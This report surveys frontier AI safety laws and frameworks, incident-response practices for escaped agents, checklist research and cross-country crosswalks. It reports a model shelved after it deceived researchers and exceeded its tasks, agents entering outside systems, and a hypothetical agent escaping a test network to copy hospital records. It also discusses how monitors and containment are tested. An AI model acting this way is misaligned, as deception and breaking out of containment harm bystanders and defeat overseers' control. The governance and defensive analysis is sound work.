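SB 53 holds developers to their own published frameworks but does not say how safe a model must be. According to METR's guide to the frontier AI laws, a developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. For a company that only just counts as large, each fine would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. The law covers incident reporting separately.

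The law gives companies a reason to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking any specific commitment they make. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how its practices meet the California and EU rules. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Having two documents may just be tidy drafting, but it could also leave the more demanding promises in the one that California would find harder to enforce.

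The EU's rules start at a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, though the AI Office can exempt a model above it or include one below it. The AI Act states the duties briefly, and a Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not, so it must show the AI Office that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

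The chapter covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of them the signatory works through much the same cycle as NIST's, with more detail about the parts that matter for frontier models:

- It writes a framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce the risks, who is responsible, and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It sends this to the AI Office, follows it and keeps it up to date.
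- It gives its evaluators enough time, computing power and access to the model. The Code recommends at least 20 business days before release, and access to a version with few safeguards where security allows.
- It brings in independent evaluators for a new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed.
- It sets a security goal that covers, at a minimum, outside attackers who do not work for a state and threats from inside the company. A model that tries to copy itself out counts as an insider.
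- Before it puts the model on the EU market, it sends the AI Office a report that justifies why the remaining risks are acceptable.

The signatory still writes its own definition of "acceptable", but unlike under NIST's voluntary framework, an official can read the justification and reject it. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

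The law has conflicted with one company's own choice about manipulation. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk through its terms of service, with restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying. The EU Code kept manipulation on its list of risks, and OpenAI's 2026 governance document includes the topic again.

California and the EU also differ in who can read a company's framework. In California anyone can read it, but no official has to judge it adequate. In the EU, the AI Office gets the framework, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

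Laws in New York and Illinois follow in 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires more detailed frameworks than California's law does. Illinois's SB 315 is the first of these laws to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but does not judge whether the models are safe. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation, although the Illinois auditor must at least be competent in frontier safety and have no financial interest in the company.

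### The White House accord

At federal level, the United States has a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

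1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
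4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks use a similar arrangement. The staff who run a control have an interest in believing it works, so other people check them and report to a board committee that can overrule managers. The third layer overlaps with the Illinois audit, because that auditor must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance.

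The accord is weak on enforcement because it creates no legal duties, though the signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text fills a single page (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), which leaves little room for thresholds or deadlines. Basu also reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the document only "a start".

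Several signatories already had some of the four layers. OpenAI has a board committee on safety, and in November it announced that four outside groups would begin assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the groups, which are Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The accord could matter most at companies with fewer of these layers, if they act on it.

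### What outside reviewers have found

METR's comparison records only whether each policy contains a given element. All 12 companies say who is accountable and how they will update the policy, and nine say how often they will test. Eight describe conditions under which they would halt development, while Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI do not. Because the comparison doesn't measure how firm each commitment is, it makes vague promises look as strong as firm ones.

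*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so nearly half of what the reviewers were looking for was weak or missing in every framework. Numerical limits on risk and clear thresholds for pausing development were among the most common gaps.

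These scores rate written frameworks, and a company with a poor one might still have excellent engineers. The criteria also reflect the reviewers' view that AI companies should manage risk as older industries do, and the scores predate the 2026 revisions. Even so, the missing numerical limits are the same gap that NIST leaves for everyone else, and the developers themselves expect the worst outcomes to be catastrophic.

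AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reaches a similar judgement by close reading. It calls the 2025 version "clearly better" than its predecessor, with a more sensible structure and more attention to models that act against their developer's wishes inside the company. But OpenAI generally did not say how confident it had to be that a safeguard worked, which makes its promise to have "safeguards" hard to break and so not worth very much.

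### The model OpenAI did not release

A framework is useful if it makes a company do something it would otherwise have avoided. The clearest candidate so far is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026. On September 28 the company confirmed the decision, saying the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. In those tests it had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond the tasks it was given, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

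OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away, even though it expected a large improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on work done without human help. This is good evidence that somebody at the company can stop a launch.

The decision is weaker evidence for the published framework. Deception is not one of its three tracked capabilities. The framework does require safeguards against misbehaviour by very capable models, and a successor to a Critical model would surely need them, so the decision may well have been an application of the framework. But OpenAI had published no pass mark for alignment. Nobody outside the company could have predicted from the framework and the test results that this model would fail, or that GPT-6 Astra, which had crossed the highest capability threshold, would have gone on sale a few weeks earlier.

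OpenAI had other reasons for caution that September. Its agents had entered outside systems over the summer, and the accord was signed the day after the announcement. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before those incidents. If that report is right, the company had the same written framework when it ignored the warnings as when it shelved the model, so something other than the framework had changed.

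The decision seems to belong to a wider tightening. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also dated September 28, argued that developers should need structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. By November, the company was acknowledging in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements had slowed its releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month. A delay of weeks is modest, and nobody has yet seen what a company would do if the requirements kept it out of the market for a year.

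### Companies that write their own limits

An objection to all these frameworks is that the company that wants to release the model also sets the limit, runs the test and can change the limit if the result is inconvenient. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 in under five months. OpenAI was rewriting its framework while Astra was approaching the framework's highest threshold.

Some of the revisions weaken the rules less than they seem to. OpenAI's old rule measured risk after safeguards, while the new one rates the model's capability and then requires safeguards. A very capable model with strong protections could therefore pass under either, even though Fortune reported that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium risk" and would now consider "high risk" ones. Other revisions have made the rules stricter, as Google DeepMind's did in April. Anthropic did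 loosen its rules when it retreated from its promise to pause.

The companies reply that they wrote the early versions before they knew much about the models they were governing. Anthropic (2026) says that two years with its policy taught it "a great deal about its benefits and its shortcomings", and that the new version adds transparency and accountability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. If a threshold from 2023 turned out to measure the wrong thing, there would be good reason to replace it.

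Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes a starting point for safety standards that all the laboratories would share.

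The first reply is a reasonable argument for changing a limit between models, but a much weaker one for changing a limit that a model is about to cross, which is when the company has the most to gain. SB 53 helps a little, because it requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A stronger rule would hold each model to the version in force when its training began, unless the new version was stricter.

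The argument from competition is harder to dismiss, but it is also the best reason for regulators, rather than companies, to set the threshold. If each developer says it cannot stop unless its competitors do too, a voluntary framework will fail in the very situation it was written for.

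## Checklists for AI risk and incident readiness

Staff have to turn the limits on an AI system into tasks for a particular day, whoever sets those limits. A checklist helps if someone can confirm each step, ideally by pointing to a record.

### From an outcome to a step

NIST's *AI RMF Playbook*, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, suggests actions for each of the framework's subcategories. Under Manage 4.3, organisations should communicate incidents and errors to the relevant people, including affected communities, and should follow and document a process for tracking, responding to and recovering from them. The hospital in the triage example could cite conversations between its nurses as evidence that it already does this.

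The Playbook's suggestions are harder to satisfy with a claim like that. NIST suggests keeping a database of reported errors, near misses and incidents, with the date, number of reports, severity and response. It also suggests recording each change to the system and regularly sharing information about errors with operators, users and affected people. If the hospital keeps such a database, an inspector can check whether it includes the nurse's remark about patients who needed an interpreter, with a date and a response.

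"Regularly" is still vague. NIST's separate catalogue of security controls, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, leaves blanks for the organisation to specify how soon staff must report suspected incidents and which authorities it must then inform. The hospital might decide that a nurse who thinks a label was wrong must tell the patient-safety office by the end of the shift, and that the office must tell the vendor within three days. The hospital could then check whether the nurse met the deadline.

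NIST's outcome includes affected communities, but the hospital's step includes only the vendor, so staff could follow it perfectly without telling any patients. Whoever writes a checklist should compare the finished version with the original outcome to see whether it leaves anyone out.

### The ten federal practices

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten voluntary practices mainly for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), the practices focus on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Few outsiders see these models, so outsiders depend heavily on the developer's own records.

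Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, had already argued for emergency protocols for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. The federal practices also draw on ordinary cybersecurity guidance, including NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025). Most of the technical steps refer to an outcome in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, so a company with a competent security team can reuse many of its records. The step about giving an agent clear instructions on the limits of its task has no such reference, presumably because conventional software, such as a database, doesn't need those instructions.

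The right-hand column below suggests evidence that a sceptical outsider could ask for.

| Stage | Practice | Evidence that somebody did it |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Results of attempts to defeat the controls, including the attempts that worked |
| Prepare | 2. Build the readiness of the organisation and its staff | Notes from the last drill, with the problems it exposed and the dates of the fixes |
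| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | A list of alerts, with who looked at each one and when |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | The share of staged misbehaviour that the monitors caught |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Complete logs, kept where the agent could not change them |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The measured time between the order to stop and the end of all activity |
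| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | A repeat of the test that failed, and the name of the person who approved the restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | A list of those affected, with the time of first contact |
| Report | 9. Notify government | The notice, its date and the agency's acknowledgement |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | The published account and any later corrections |

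Suppose a developer leaves an agent working on a practice network over a weekend. At 10 p.m. on Saturday, the agent gets out of the network, enters the appointment system of a hospital unconnected to the test, and copies some records.

The first practice is mostly familiar security measures, such as giving the agent access only to what its task requires and having a quick way to stop it. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weak points often. Developers should have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them, but use AI attackers only where a stray action could not harm a critical system.

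The second practice, which concerns people, is that the developer should decide in advance how to recognise incidents and near misses and how to score their severity. It should also run drills, give outsiders a way to report problems, and work with independent auditors. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now companies may rate the same incident differently.

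A drill is better evidence of readiness than a written plan, because people can fail it. Few organisations are prepared for AI failures, according to a presentation of the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from IQT, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. In one of its exercises, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake-detection tool while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. The team must decide whom to tell and whether the tool's earlier verdicts still stand. A company that has practised only for security breaches may not know who makes these decisions.

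An auditor can also easily test the reporting channel by sending a message on a Saturday night and seeing who answers. The hospital's IT staff might notice the intruding agent before the developer does. If they report it on Saturday night to a sales inbox that no one opens until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent could have 35 hours in the appointment system.

The detection practices treat monitoring the agent and testing the monitors as separate tasks. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, the agencies caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor and restrain agents. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this work because of the volume of data. Human reviewers cannot read everything, but they can stage escapes and count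 how many the monitors catch, provided they stage enough for the result to be meaningful.

In the response stage, the developer could destroy evidence by shutting the agent down. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, and the logs may be lost if staff discard it after a run. Even so, staff should not delay a shutdown to preserve evidence while an agent is inside a hospital's system. If the developer continuously copies the logs to a place the agent cannot reach, it can stop the agent without losing them. It should also record its decisions, since an investigator will want to know why an alert at 10 p.m. led to a shutdown only at 2 a.m. The delay may have been because nobody on duty knew they were allowed to stop the run. Johnson reports that the guidance calls for shutdown policies that settle when to take a model or a test offline.

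Before the agent resumes work, the developer has to verify and strengthen its containment. A capable agent may find another route after the developer closes the one it used, so the test should include similar routes. Johnson also reports that the agencies want senior executives personally involved in decisions to pause or restart, after staff have told them about the risks. Their approval means little if the briefing left out important risks, such as those to the hospital.

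### Telling victims, government and the public

Coordinating with affected parties can be difficult because a genuine warning can look like a scam. Suppose a company's AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems, and the hospital's receptionist gets an email from the company, which they have never heard of, reporting the break-in and asking for a call back. A prepared developer would go through the hospital's security contact or a national cybersecurity agency, and would have a way for the hospital to confirm who is calling.

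The hospital then needs facts it can act on, such as which records the agent opened, whether it copied or changed any, when it entered and left, and whether it still has access. The hospital may have to warn patients, and it cannot do that with only a general assurance about the developer's security. The developer will not have every answer on the first day, but it should call anyway and say which facts it has confirmed, because waiting for a full investigation leaves the hospital unable to protect itself.

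To notify government of an incident, a developer needs to know in advance which agency to contact and who may send the notice without waiting for a committee. A template helps if it lets the developer mark details as unknown. The practice is voluntary, but a law may also require the developer to report the same event by a deadline, so the legal team should work out the overlap before an incident.

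The public account serves people who had no part in the event, including other developers with the same weakness. They need to know what the agent did, who noticed, how long it took and what the company changed. They also need dates. Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications months after the first of them, and readers can't judge its response without knowing when the company found out. A company may have good reasons to leave out some details, such as a flaw that others could still exploit or the name of a victim who wants privacy. Fear of lawsuits is a weaker reason, and legislators could ease that fear with a safe harbour, a legal promise to protect those who report in good faith.

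### Checklists for organisations that only use AI

The ten practices may also apply to deployers, and the NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use these systems to adopt them. But a hospital that buys its triage model from a vendor will find the practices of limited use because it cannot, for example, check how the vendor restricts copies of the model's weights.

Australia's National AI Centre wrote its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) for ordinary businesses as well as specialists. Its six practices are to decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. Starting with accountability suits the hospital better than starting with an agent that might escape its containment, as the federal practices do, because the hospital's model is more likely to mislabel a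 patient than to break into another organisation's systems.

A shorter list comes from Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to security incidents. Saul has four steps for an organisation to take before an incident:

- List the accounts, keys and permissions that the AI system uses.
- Map where its data come from and where they go.
- Write down how it fails, including failures that look like normal behaviour.
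- Draw up a decision tree for containing it, covering what staff can isolate without stopping essential work and what it would cost to do nothing.

The third step would have helped with the interpreter problem, since the labels looked normal and the monthly average never changed. The fourth makes the hospital compare two bad options before anyone is tired and under pressure. Saul's list does not include telling anybody, so a hospital using it would have to add steps for notifying the vendor, the patients and the regulator.

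Organisations that let AI agents act on their own need another checklist question about which tasks to hand over. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents bring additional risks, and says they can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Rescheduling a routine eye test might qualify as such a task, but deciding which emergency patient can wait does not.

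### Whether checklists work

Nobody has shown that an AI checklist reduces incidents. The best-known study of practitioners, *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), looked at whether people would use one. Madaio, Stark and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 people who worked on AI systems. They found that a checklist could turn informal habits into an agreed process and support employees who raised concerns alone, but that its value would depend on the organisation's culture. An engineer can point to an unfinished item when arguing for a launch to be delayed, but this helps only if managers are willing to delay it.

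Surgery has much better data on checklists. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through in three pauses: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared about 3,700 patients treated before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with about 4,000 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11% to 7%.

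Five years later, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) published *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, which covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study was large enough to detect a large effect. If the checklist had cut deaths by the same proportion as in the 2009 study, there would have been roughly 400 deaths after it was introduced, instead of roughly 690. The data are still consistent with a reduction of up to about a fifth, which would be well worth having.

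The hospitals' different starting points probably explain part of the difference. In 2009 most of the improvement came from four hospitals in poorer countries, where deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four richer hospitals they fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance. Ontario's surgeons may already have been doing much of what the checklist required.

How the hospitals introduced the checklist may matter as much. The eight hospitals chose to take part and had help from researchers. Ontario's hospitals had to report their compliance publicly, and nearly all reported using the checklist for almost every operation. Lucian Leape, a physician who studied medical errors, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that many teams had probably not really used it. He also thought three months was too short to change how teams work. The 2009 result may also overstate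 the checklist's benefit, since the study had no comparison group and people often take more care when researchers are watching.

The federal practices are more like the Ontario programme if a company adopts them because the federal government wants it to. They have the most to offer developers whose testing is careless and may change little for careful ones. Researchers could not repeat the surgical studies for escaped agents, because serious escapes are too rare and companies count them differently. They could instead measure, for example, how long teams take to stop an agent in an unannounced drill before and after adopting the practices.

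### Ticking boxes and using judgement

A common complaint about checklists is that staff stop thinking once they have ticked the last box. Ontario's experience makes this worry hard to dismiss. The problem may be worse for AI because agents change quickly, so a list written in October can miss the failure that matters in March. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) chose not to list best practices in its document on AI incident response. NIST, NSA and CISA do list them, but expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details.

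A checklist can leave people free to use their judgement on the decisions that need it. If it lists the phone number of the person who can stop an AI agent, an engineer handling an incident at 2 a.m. can concentrate on deciding whether the agent's behaviour is dangerous. This works for steps with a clear answer, but it works badly for items such as "risks considered", because anyone can tick them and there is no way to check whether the tick is accurate.

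Better-worded questions make a checklist more useful. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, has a nine-question readiness test based on the failures in one incident. One item is whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its files or "only say you found no evidence of tampering". Another is whether it has rehearsed two or more serious incidents in the same week. Both are difficult to answer without learning something about the organisation's readiness. SANS calls the test "not an audit", so the score does not certify that an organisation is ready.

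### What the victims get

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the federal guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The objection has some merit. The first seven practices deal mainly with the developer's own agents, staff and systems, and only the eighth deals mainly with the people affected. Because all ten are voluntary, they give the hospital no right to see the agent's logs, no enforceable deadline for a call and no compensation.

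The agencies had good reason to write for developers, who are best placed to stop an agent before it reaches anyone. Preventing an escape helps a hospital more than a prompt apology does. The second practice, if developers follow it, also gives victims a way to raise the alarm. Potential victims can prepare too. Another of the SANS questions is whether an organisation's response plan covers a break-in caused by a vendor's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what the organisation owes its customers. But that is a lot to expect of a small clinic that has never heard of the company whose agent is in its files.

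NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants in May and lists future work on evidence, information sharing, and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. The hospital whose appointment records were copied belongs to none of these three groups, since it never chose to use the agent. The simplest addition for such victims would be a list of what a developer should give them on the first day, starting with the name of a person they can reach by phone.

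## How frameworks are compared across countries

A vendor that sells the same triage model in Denver, Singapore and Berlin faces three sets of rules, which cover many of the same topics in different words. To avoid doing the same work three times, its staff can use a crosswalk, which matches the requirements of one framework to those of another.

### How a crosswalk works

A crosswalk lists the smallest numbered parts of one framework and matches each to passages on the same topic in another. The crosswalk between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 lists NIST's subcategories in the left column and ISO clauses and controls in the right. For example, NIST's subcategory Govern 1.3 calls for ways "to determine the needed level of risk management activities" according to the organisation's risk tolerance. The crosswalk matches it to clauses 6.1.1 (general planning for risk),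 6.1.2 (AI risk assessment) and 6.1.3 (AI risk treatment).

Govern 1.3 matches the ISO clauses reasonably well. Under Govern 1.3, the vendor decides how much attention each system needs, such as more for a triage model than for a spam filter. Under the ISO clauses, it sets criteria for acceptable risk (6.1.1), estimates how likely and how serious each risk is (6.1.2), and chooses controls for the risks that are too high (6.1.3). A vendor with an ISO certificate should already have records of all this, so its staff know where to look if an American hospital asks about Govern 1.3.

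But the row doesn't show that meeting the three clauses is enough to meet Govern 1.3. The vendor could assess every risk as ISO requires and still spend as much time on its spam filter as on its triage model.

Two texts on the same topic can also differ in their thresholds, expected evidence and penalties. The EU and California both require developers of frontier models to manage severe risks, so any crosswalk would match the two duties. But the EU's computing threshold is normally a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would usually fall under only the EU's duty. NIST lets the vendor decide how to demonstrate Govern 1.3, while an ISO auditor expects written criteria, recorded results and managers' approval of the remaining risks. A vendor that neglects its risk assessment faces no penalty under NIST's framework, but it could lose its certificate under ISO's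 and be fined under the EU AI Act once the high-risk duties apply.

Clause 6.1.2 appears beside at least eight NIST subcategories, so a vendor can match all of those rows with a single careless risk assessment.

Microsoft supplied this crosswalk, which NIST hosts. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a sign that either document fully covers the other. Microsoft worked from the final draft of the ISO standard. The table contains errors: Govern 5.2 appears twice with different matches, and one of the matches for documenting test methods is a control on communicating incidents. Readers have to buy the ISO standard to check the right-hand column.

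### The crosswalk between the US and Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) created AI Verify, which it describes as a testing framework and software toolkit. Companies use it to test their AI systems and document their processes against 11 principles, such as fairness and accountability. In October 2023, NIST and IMDA published a crosswalk, or joint mapping, between AI Verify and NIST's framework. Singapore's digital ministry said in its announcement, *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, that neither government had completed such a mapping with another government before.

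An agreed crosswalk has an advantage over one supplied by a company, because the bodies that wrote the two documents have both accepted the matches. NIST (2023) and IMDA matched all 19 of NIST's categories to AI Verify, but their crosswalk is very coarse because it matches some categories to whole blocks of items. For example, it lists fairness items 7.1 to 7.9 beside the category on a culture that considers and communicates AI risk. A company would have to work out for itself which of the nine it needed.

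A second, more detailed crosswalk, supplied by IMDA and hosted by NIST (2025), matches individual actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile to individual items in AI Verify. Even so, 19 NIST actions share the same accountability item, and all four actions on environmental impact share one item on wellbeing. A company that completed the wellbeing item could not assume it had taken all four environmental actions.

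The AI Verify Foundation says the 2023 crosswalk will let companies use AI Verify to achieve the outcomes of both frameworks. This may save work, but it gives companies no legal protection, since both frameworks are voluntary and neither government promised to accept one in place of the other. Japan began its comparison with NIST more cautiously, with a crosswalk of terminology in April 2024 and one of concepts that September. Starting with terminology was sensible because official texts define even a word like "incident" very differently.

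### Claims of percentage overlap

Some vendors reduce a comparison to one number. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* reports that NIST's framework covers 21% of Singapore's AI governance framework. The top of the page lists 23 matched controls and 29 gaps, but the text below lists 11 and 41. Both pairs add up to 52, so the coverage could be 21% or 44%. It's also unclear what the 52 controls are, since NIST's framework has 72 subcategories in 19 categories.

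When The Art of Service compares the same two frameworks in the opposite direction, it finds matches for 23% of items, or 52% if the count at the top of its page is right. NIST and IMDA found a match for every NIST category, which would make 100%, but they used AI Verify and compared much broader units.

A percentage would be of limited use even if the vendor had counted correctly. Suppose one framework has 10 requirements, another has 100, and the longer one includes everything in the shorter one. The overlap is 100% of the shorter framework but only 10% of the longer one. The figure also gives every requirement the same weight, so a company could reach 95% without meeting the requirement about switching the system off. A list of the unmatched requirements would be more useful to a buyer.

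### What the rules require in each country

The legal duties vary more than the frameworks do. In the EU, the triage vendor will need a full risk-management process. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) exempts hospitals covered by federal health-privacy law from most of its requirements. For triage, such a hospital owes its patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

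| Place and text | Who it covers | What it requires | Whether it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, high-risk systems (2024, amended 2026) | Providers and deployers of AI for listed uses or in regulated products | Risk management, testing, records and human oversight | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | National authorities; the AI Office for some systems |
| EU: AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (2024) | Developers of the most capable models | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Yes, now | AI Office |
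| US federal: budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI | Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight | Yes for agencies; NIST's framework is voluntary for companies | The agencies themselves, under White House oversight |
| California: SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model | Yes, now | State attorney general |
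| New York: RAISE Act; Illinois: SB 315 (2026) | Largely the same developers | Much the same, with more detailed frameworks in New York and yearly audits in Illinois | From January 2027; Illinois's framework and audit duties from January 2028 | State attorneys general |
| Texas: HB 149 (2025) | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state | No general risk-management duty; bans some intentional harms | Yes, now | State attorney general |
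| Colorado: SB 26-189 (2026) | Developers and deployers of tools that influence decisions on loans, jobs, housing and similar matters | Documentation, notices, a chance of human review, records for three years | From January 2027 | State attorney general |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI (2023), with the Cybersecurity Law as amended in 2025 | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Control illegal content; security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion | Yes | Cyberspace Administration of China and other ministries |
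| South Korea: AI Basic Act (2025) | Companies that offer AI in the Korean market, with more duties for high-impact systems and very large models | Risk-management plans, explanations, human oversight, records | Yes, since January 2026, with an initial grace period for fines | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Japan: AI Promotion Act (2025) and AI Guidelines for Business | Businesses that develop or use AI | Cooperate with government policy; the guidelines add risk assessment | The Act does, but without penalties; the guidelines do not | The government can investigate and advise but not fine |
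| Singapore: AI Verify (updated 2025) | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Tests and process checks against 11 principles | No | Nobody; IMDA oversees its development |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act (2025) | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by purely automated means | Tell people, let them contest the decision, provide human intervention | Yes | The data protection regulator |
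| Australia: Guidance for AI Adoption (2025) | Any organisation that chooses to use it | Six practices, starting with accountability | No | Nobody, though consumer, privacy and safety laws still apply |

The entries for countries outside the EU and the United States only outline the named texts, and later amendments or sector rules may add duties. Kyrychenko and colleagues had to read five laws and regulations to cover AI in China and four for South Korea. The UK government has mostly worked through existing regulators, so the UK row covers only one kind of decision. A British hospital whose nurses make the final triage decision would probably fall outside that row, but it still has to follow health and equality law.

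A crosswalk table could also list very different duties in the same row under "risk management". China's rules concentrate on the content a model produces for the public, Colorado's on what a lender tells an applicant, and California's on catastrophes.

### What the EU's Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text, gives late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments as the reasons. Most other parts of the Act already apply, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

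- Bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025. A ban on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material joined them on December 2, 2026.
- Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.
- Transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, have applied since August 2026. Providers of systems that generate synthetic content and were already on sale had until December 2, 2026 to mark that content as artificial.
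- Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus softened this duty, which used to require them to ensure a sufficient level of it.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit and emergency triage, now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. The duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, now apply from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2, 2027. The National Law Review cautions companies against treating the delay as a broad pause, although it is close to one for a vendor whose only AI product is a triage model.

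If the vendor puts its model on the market before December 2, 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the vendor later changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include public hospitals, must comply by August 2, 2030 at the latest. The exemption could discourage the vendor from fixing the interpreter problem, because a redesign could bring the model under the rules sooner. A hospital could counter this by requiring the fix in its contract.

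Enforcement also depends on national governments, because it can begin in practice only once a member state has set up its supervisory authority (Data Protection Report, 2026).

### When one framework counts under another law

A crosswalk has no legal effect unless a law says that following another text counts as compliance or gives a company a defence.

The EU links standards to legal duties mainly through harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers, though an authority can still show otherwise. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such status, so a vendor's certificate for it is only supporting evidence of compliance.

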